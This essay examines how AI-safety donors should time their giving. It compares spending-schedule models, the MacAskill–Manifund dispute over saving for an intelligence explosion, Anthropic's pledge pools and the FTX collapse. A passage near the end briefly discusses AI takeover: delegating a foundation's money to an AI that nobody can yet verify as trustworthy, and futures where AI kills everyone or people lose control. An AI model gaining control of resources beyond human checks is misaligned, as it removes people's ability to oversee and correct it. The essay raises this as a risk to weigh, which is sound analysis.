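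The model combines the two stocks into one measure of preparedness, S, in which a lot of research only partly makes up for a lack of influence. If AI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

This is an S-shaped curve, where S0 is the level of preparedness that gives even odds and l is the steepness. The best schedule maximises the average of Q over the possible arrival dates, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes.

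AI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030. The brackets show how much higher the chance of success is than with constant spending of 4% a year.

| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
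| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

Funders were then spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer advised them to spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. They found that the best schedule usually did 5–15% better than spending only the investment returns. Because these gains are proportional, a 15% improvement accounts for roughly four percentage points of the chance of success, which is about 32% with their standard inputs. Halving the budget lowers the chance by 31%, more than most of the timing mistakes in the table do.

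Spending rates vary most when safety is hard, probably because of the S-shaped curve. On its flat lower part, extra research barely changes the odds. A funder with decades to go can save until they have enough money to reach the steep part, but one who expects AI by 2030 has to try right away.

The model's obvious weak point is its roughly 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He assumed that the money would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%, because effective altruism's funds had grown from about $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after the model came out. With growth of only 5%, the best spending rate was lower but still above the rate at which funders were spending.

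The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer called its biggest weakness. Trammell thought the approach was reasonable for someone who controls the whole safety budget, but that anyone else is in a strategic game with other funders, of the kind he had studied. He also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the figures unreliable. One concerned a "fire alarm" period just before advanced AI arrives, when funders know it is close and can spend quickly. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending in that period.

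A month later, Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges for nearly every input and looked for spending schedules that did well across all of them. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. The best schedule with one change of rate was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He ran few samples, but funders should take these figures more seriously than any others from this work because they don't depend on getting 40 guesses right. They are also much closer to the 3% that funders were already spending.

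### Heavy spending after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the community holds resources that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can convert them into direct work that soon goes out of date. In every case they tried, the heaviest spending began only after the most likely year for AI to arrive. A reader asked whether this result was a reason to reject the model.

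Waiting until after the most likely arrival year to spend heavily is less absurd than it sounds, because that year comes early in a log-normal distribution. With a 2030 median, the most likely year is around 2024, when about nine-tenths of the probability is still to come. The assumption that the community's capacity grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% later is more open to objection, because few investments grow at 20% for long. Waiting is better as long as that growth outpaces the yearly fall in the probability of arrival, so with slower growth the heavy spending would start sooner.

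A funder also has to choose which arrival date to plan for. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the main model to estimate how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong one. A funder who goes from being nearly certain of a 2039 median to being nearly certain of a 2027 one gains about 40% by switching schedules. Switching in the other direction gains about 20%. Moving less than ten percentage points of belief from one date to the other changes almost nothing. A funder therefore loses much more by being confident in the wrong date than by leaving an uncertain estimate unrefined.

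The middle row of the table matched forecasts at the time. In October 2022, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts have since moved earlier and their range has narrowed. Some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. A funder who agrees with these executives is closer to the top row, but even that row's rates were for someone who started in 2022 and had about eight years before advanced AI arrived.

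### Spreading gifts evenly up to an unknown date

Dickens (2026) returned to the question in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* because he had put much of his earnings from a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, and that money might be most of what he ever gives. His new model is far simpler than the one from 2021 and assumes that money has no value after AI arrives. He couldn't tell whether the compounding effects of early gifts outweigh the better information behind later ones, so he decided that he would give the same amount every year if he knew when AI would arrive.

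He doesn't know it, so he divides the money among the possible dates in proportion to their probability and spreads each part evenly up to its date. If p(t) is the chance that AI arrives in year t, the gift in year T, as a share of starting capital, is

the sum of p(t)/t over all years t from T onwards

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. The donor spends half the money over five years, at 20% a year, and the other half over ten, at 10% a year. Together, these come to 15% of starting capital a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If the median arrival date is seven years away, the first gift is about 20% of capital, and later gifts shrink. Dickens got similar results from a log-normal distribution and from a Pareto distribution, which gives more weight to very late dates. He set the Pareto distribution to rule out arrival in the first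 three years. He recommends redoing the calculation before each gift, because each year without AI changes the odds.

Dickens's rule sometimes gives a spending schedule close to the optimal one, though the rule itself doesn't maximise anything. In the five-or-ten-year example, a donor with η = 1 and no investment returns would do best to give 13.3% a year for the first five years and 6.7% a year for the next five, since each gift should be proportional to the chance that AI has not yet arrived. The gap is much larger when AI might arrive almost immediately. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and a seven-year median, Dickens's rule gives about 25% in the first year, while the best plan for η = 1 gives about 10%. The rule spends all the money set aside for an arrival next year, without adjusting for the money set aside for later dates that also funds work in that year.

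### What return should a donor expect?

Dickens left out investment returns. A commenter, OscarD, called them "a pretty key thing to include", given how well AI investments had done. Dickens answered that he usually assumes a 5% annual return after inflation, which would barely affect the result.

OscarD thought returns of 50–100% a year were reasonable, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. A separate argument is that if AI, robotics, chips and their supply chains are about 3% of the world's capital now and become the vast majority of it after AI takes off, simply owning those industries would return about 30 times the money over a decade, or about 40% a year. OscarD thought more targeted bets could beat that.

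Dickens objected that a donor who extrapolates from the past should use the long-run market return of about 5%, and that one who expects AI to do better needs to explain why other investors haven't already bid up the prices. Stocks that do very well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards, and mutual funds that outperform tend to fall back to average. He is right that a few good years are poor evidence that high returns will continue, but this doesn't refute the 30-fold argument, which concerns the future size of the industry. However, that argument works only if investors in general are underestimating AI. It also assumes that all of the industry's growth goes to today's shareholders, when much of it may go to people who put in new capital later.

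How much this matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table applies the single-funder formula to a donor who faces a 10% chance each year that AI arrives and makes money worthless.

| How quickly extra spending loses value | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.7 | 12% | 6% | Waiting another year always looks better |
| η = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| η = 2 | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |

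The exponent of 0.3 that Cook and Corlouer used for research corresponds to η = 0.7. If their guess is right, a donor who expects very high returns should save. With η = 2, the same donor should spend faster, because they will be so much richer later. Requiring equal gifts also makes high returns a reason to spend faster. With a known date ten years away, a 50% return would raise the first gift under Dickens's rule from 10% of the money to about 34%. OscarD was right that returns matter, but adding them to this rule would speed up giving. Whether high returns favor saving or spending depends on η, which nobody has measured for AI safety.

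### Which work to pay for first

Funders also have to decide what to buy with the money they spend early. Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that some work is worth far more when done early, while other work is worth far more when done late. Direct research suffers from what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done too early is worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

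Other kinds of work also benefit from an early start. Changing a movement's direction does more good before it has built up resources for the wrong task. Earlier training is useful for longer. Recruitment and fundraising can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought an early hour spent on growth could be worth ten times as much as an ordinary one. Some research must also be done in sequence, though he was least sure how many years that takes. He therefore recommended mostly groundwork for the next decade and more direct research later, with some early research to learn about the problem and give the field credibility.

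That advice assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord relied on a survey in which experts' median date was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. If AI instead has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median of seven years, work that takes 15 years to produce results has only a 23% chance of doing so in time. A tenfold advantage would shrink to about 2.3-fold, which is still worth having, but a twofold advantage would become a loss.

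Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for early direct work, because only people working now can help if AI comes soon, while many others will have time to work on safety if it comes late. He compared arrival within 20 years with arrival 20 to 70 years away by multiplying three ratios. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that the early case was 0.22 times as likely, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth as much total effort. An extra unit of work on the early case was therefore worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about three times as much as one on the later case. When he assumed instead that present work attracts a proportional amount of future work, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. The colleagues'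 estimates varied enough to reverse either result.

The case for spending later has become stronger since AI began to do research itself, because better models can make later safety work more productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs this trade-off in a model of when to pause AI development, rather than when to donate. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of the path to advanced AI, but more of it becomes outdated along the way. In one scenario, a year-long pause for safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if it starts once AI can automate coding, and starting later does no better.

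## The dispute over saving money for an intelligence explosion

Donors who care mainly about the long-term future have another reason to save, because some periods probably offer far more influence over the future than others, and donors can save their money for those periods. In a 2019 essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill argued that the present is very unlikely to be the most influential period. He reasoned that humanity may last for a huge number of centuries, so before considering any evidence, we should assign a tiny probability to this century being the most influential. He thought the evidence that the present is special, including the evidence about AI, was too weak to outweigh that low starting probability. People also learn more over time about how to influence the future. For example, an altruist trying to do so in 1600 would probably have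 spent money on the wrong thing.

The main reply, from Toby Ord and others in the comments, was that the starting point is too low. Humanity can go extinct only once, and after an event like that nothing is left to influence, so early centuries are more likely to be decisive than late ones. Suppose humanity could last 10,000 centuries. If each is equally likely to be the decisive one, this century's chance is 0.01%. If instead each century has a 1% chance of settling the future for good, provided that no earlier one has, this century's chance is 1%. Starting from 1%, it takes much weaker evidence about AI to conclude that this century is likely to be the decisive one.

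MacAskill has since moved closer to his critics' views on AI. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Saving for a period only a few years away avoids most of the problems of a fund that has to last for centuries.

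### MacAskill's case for waiting

MacAskill made the new case in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson released on 30 July 2026. The research was at an early stage, and Forethought's *William MacAskill* page still listed no paper on the subject in late November.

MacAskill thinks donors who take advanced AI seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets haven't priced in its effects. He rejects the assumption behind most of the spending models that money loses its value when AI arrives, and thinks donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Charities now grow slowly because good staff are hard to find, but AI that can replace human workers would remove that limit. Donors could then pay for huge amounts of research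 on defences against pandemics, on computer security, or on neglected subjects such as population ethics. He expects a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions.

The upper end of his range is hard to believe for the biggest companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion. A hundredfold rise would make it worth $150 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. A tenfold rise is easier to imagine, but it would still mean that investors have badly mispriced some of the most closely watched shares. One commenter said that if such returns were that easy to get, everyone able to follow the advice should start a trading firm to rival the very profitable Jane Street.

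MacAskill has his own doubts about waiting, because giving money away well at a large scale may require years of practical experience that AI labour cannot speed up. A sudden flood of money could also attract grifters. Donors might change their aims while they wait, so he suggests they irrevocably give their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Trammell's model favours waiting most for small donors, because other funders in that model spend too early, whereas here most of the money is expected to arrive late.

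### Five per cent or half?

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replied for Manifund, a platform that helps donors fund projects and gives budgets to individuals who choose grants. She reported that MacAskill estimates in an unpublished draft that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. Manifund would like to distribute some of this money, and the post suggests giving $100 million to its own programme. MacAskill's institute also takes donations, so advice to hold money back could reduce its income in the short run, although he would still fund work like its research on preparing for an intelligence explosion.

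If the budget means everything a donor has set aside to give, and the money earns nothing, MacAskill's figure comes to spending about 1.5% of the remaining money a year, and Manifund's to between 10% and 18%. In the model with η = 1 and a constant yearly chance that advanced AI arrives, the best rate is 10% if the median arrival date is seven years away and 1.5% if it is 46 years away. MacAskill expects advanced AI much sooner than 46 years from now, but his rate is low because he thinks money will still be useful after it arrives.

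Manifund's first argument is that other donors will get richer just as quickly as a donor who waits. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion already hold AI shares, and many of them have promised to give but can't sell yet. Carol N imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. The donor's $10 billion would then be only about 1% of the funding.

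The donor's share does fall from 50% to 1%, but the tenfold growth doesn't cause this, because it applies to both sums. The share falls only because yearly giving is assumed to rise from $2 billion to $100 billion before counting any growth in share prices. Whether that is realistic depends on how much new money is coming and what its owners want to do with it.

### How much money is coming, and when?

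Anthropic's shares are the best-documented source. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of money. The values below use the closing price on 23 November.

| Pool | Value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching gifts | About $70 billion | For most holders, by mid-May 2027 |
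| The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | About $118 billion | By mid-November 2027, with a portion around mid-May |

Restrictions on selling shares end on these dates at the latest, and could end earlier if the company's results are well timed, but nobody has to give by then. Shares that employees put in donor-advised funds may take even longer to reach charities. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They do have one less reason to delay than most company founders, because according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

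The three pools add up to about $260 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has roughly the same amount and has committed $25 billion of it over an unspecified period. Giving away $100 billion a year would use up all of this money in about five years. Much of it will go to other causes. Anthropic's fund, for example, may send money directly to groups such as workers affected by AI. A trillion dollars a year would be well above the $617 billion that Americans gave to all causes in 2025.

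ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports a lower estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Suppose a tenth of that, $3.7 billion, goes to AI safety and then grows tenfold with the shares. The donor's $10 billion would then be 21% of the total, alongside $37 billion from others. The table compares the good done by giving $1 billion now, alongside $1 billion from others, with the good done by giving $10 billion later.

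| Other donors' giving later | η = 1 | η = 0.7 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion a year (Manifund) | Giving now does 70 times as much good | 10 times | 2.6 times |
| $37 billion a year | 2.9 times | About equal | About half as much |

So Manifund's argument is strong if returns to extra spending diminish quickly, but waiting does as well or better if they diminish more slowly and the flow of new money is smaller. AI labour increases the good a later gift does by less than it increases the research the gift buys, because everyone else's money buys more research too. If every later dollar buys ten times as much research, then with η = 0.7 the later gift does twice as much good as it would without AI labour, and with η = 1 it does no more.

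These figures give equal weight to work done now and work done during the explosion. MacAskill could accept Manifund's forecast of new money and still favour waiting if he thinks the later work is sufficiently more important. Other donors may also ignore the causes he cares about. A trillion dollars a year for medical research, for example, would barely reduce the value of a grant for population ethics.

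### What can the field use now?

Estimates from 2025 put annual spending on technical AI safety research at about $100 million, and the whole field's annual spending in the hundreds of millions. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2025 his fortune was above $10 billion, with perhaps half of it intended for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, another funder, reportedly holds several hundred million dollars and paid out about $30 million in 2025. Carol N's imaginary gift of $1 billion would be well over half of a year's funding.

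It is much less clear that the field could spend the money. MacAskill thinks there are good opportunities now for "hundreds of millions per year", according to Manifund. People who run or advise safety projects say that promising ones go unfunded and that grant decisions often take three to six months. But some of the big funders could already spend several times more than they do, which suggests they lack people to find, check and start projects. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

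Political work can probably grow fastest. In 2025, supporters of AI safety were spending only about $10 million a year on influencing American policy. Canelakes reports that Anthropic alone gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Carol N expected total spending on American elections to reach $20 billion in 2026, and probably more in 2028. A donor who waits until 2029 cannot influence either election. But extra campaign money has diminishing returns too, and the law caps what one donor can give directly to a candidate.

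Manifund's second argument is that organisations need years to grow, however much money they have. They have to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn a reputation. An organisation that spends $10 million a year and doubles its spending every year will reach $80 million after three years and $1 billion after almost seven. If the intelligence explosion starts in 2029, donors who want to be spending billions on such organisations by then have to start funding their growth now. Donors also get better at giving by making grants and seeing the results.

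MacAskill agrees with much of this. He divides a donor's options into ordinary gifts, investing to give more later, and spending now on things that will let the donor give more, and more effectively, when it matters most. He thinks the last option will often look best. Carol N answers that ordinary gifts to young organisations already do this. If she is right, the two sides mainly disagree about how many such organisations there are, and funders could find out by trying to fund more of them. MacAskill's 5% is hard to reconcile with his own worry about practical experience, because a donor who has given away only 5% of the budget by the end of 2029 will have had little practice giving on the scale he has in mind.

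### Who will be in control?

Manifund's third argument is that people may have lost their influence by the time MacAskill wants them to spend. MacAskill suggests that a donor could "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Carol N says that waiting for much better AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. This is a serious problem for delegation, because the donor would have to trust the AI before anyone had worked out how to make AI trustworthy. It is less of a problem if the donor pays AI systems to do particular jobs whose results people can check, such as finding security flaws.

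Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He thinks saved money will be useless if AI has killed everyone or people have lost control, and worth far less if things are going well, because there will be plenty of funding and the best chances to make a difference will have passed. He doesn't object to hedging between possible futures, but he thinks buying AI shares also speeds up the danger. That effect is probably small when a donor buys shares from another investor, since the company receives nothing directly. It is larger when the company sells new shares, as Anthropic did in November to raise $81.3 billion.

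In an online discussion of the dispute, a reader answering Mowshowitz granted that MacAskill hardly seems to discuss risk in the podcast, but explained that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ very widely in value. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future after that is a quarter as good as the best possible one. Removing all risk of extinction would gain 5% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.25), while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 60% (0.8 × 0.75). A donor who believes this still has a lot to work on after the danger of extinction has passed, and may have a better idea of how to do it once the intelligence explosion is under way.

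This explains why MacAskill is less worried than Mowshowitz about spending too late to prevent a catastrophe. But the 60% measures the size of the problem, and a donor may be able to solve very little of it. The best chances to help may also have passed. If a few companies or governments make the important decisions early in the explosion, a foundation that starts spending halfway through will be too late to influence them.

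### Should people with AI shares sell them to donate?

For the staff of AI companies, saving usually means keeping shares they already own. One reason to sell is that other AI safety donors own the same shares. If the price rises tenfold, they will all be rich, and the best projects will have plenty of funding offers. Political influence will also cost more, because the people who oppose AI regulation hold AI shares too. Another reason to sell is that the shares are likely to rise most if AI progresses very quickly, which is when there is least time to use the money. If progress is slow, there is more time, but the shares are less likely to beat the market.

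The best argument for waiting is that donors will know more in a year. Suppose a donor thinks $1 for their favourite project now does as much good as $1.60 for it next year, but that being free to change their mind makes next year's money worth 25% more. They should wait only if they expect their shares to rise by more than 28% (1.60 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28). Without that freedom, the figure would be 60%. Fast-growing AI shares could rise by more than either figure, so the expected return matters a good deal for these donors.

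A gift can also lock money into the wrong legal form. Donor-advised funds generally pay only registered charities, and American law limits how much lobbying those charities can do. Someone who puts shares in such a fund and later decides that a lobbying group would do more good can't get the money back. Anthropic's matching scheme makes the choice harder for longer-serving employees, because it adds three shares for each one they pledge. A $1 gift becomes $4, so a lobbying group that doesn't qualify for the match would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Employees who can't sell their shares yet might arrange a swap, in which another donor funds AI safety now and the employee later gives to that donor's preferred cause.

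Both sides have something to gain. Shareholders who decide that holding is better for the world keep their wealth and may never give it away. Many of the people urging them to sell are employees of AI safety groups or advisers to donors, and would receive or direct the money.

### The money that FTX promised

AI safety groups have counted on a donor's fortune before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money, committed about $160 million in grants in its first several months. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff and MacAskill, an adviser, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several effective altruism charities, later agreed to return about $27 million it had already received to FTX's bankrupt estate.

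Anthropic is a very different business, with $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. But its pledges still depend on one share price, and the founders' pledges also depend on seven people not changing their minds. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were worth $156 billion in total, but two trading days later that figure had fallen to about $144 billion. A charity that relies on those pledges to hire staff this winter could have to lay them off before the money arrives.

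FTX's collapse also weakens Manifund's case for giving now, which relies on a lot of new money arriving later. If none arrived and existing donors' investments still grew tenfold, the donor in Carol N's example would supply half of the funding whether they gave now or waited. With η = 1, both choices would do equal good. A crash in AI shares could stop the new money from arriving, but it would also shrink the savings of anyone who had followed MacAskill's advice to invest in AI. A donor who wants a reserve in case the pledges fail would therefore be safer keeping it in other assets.
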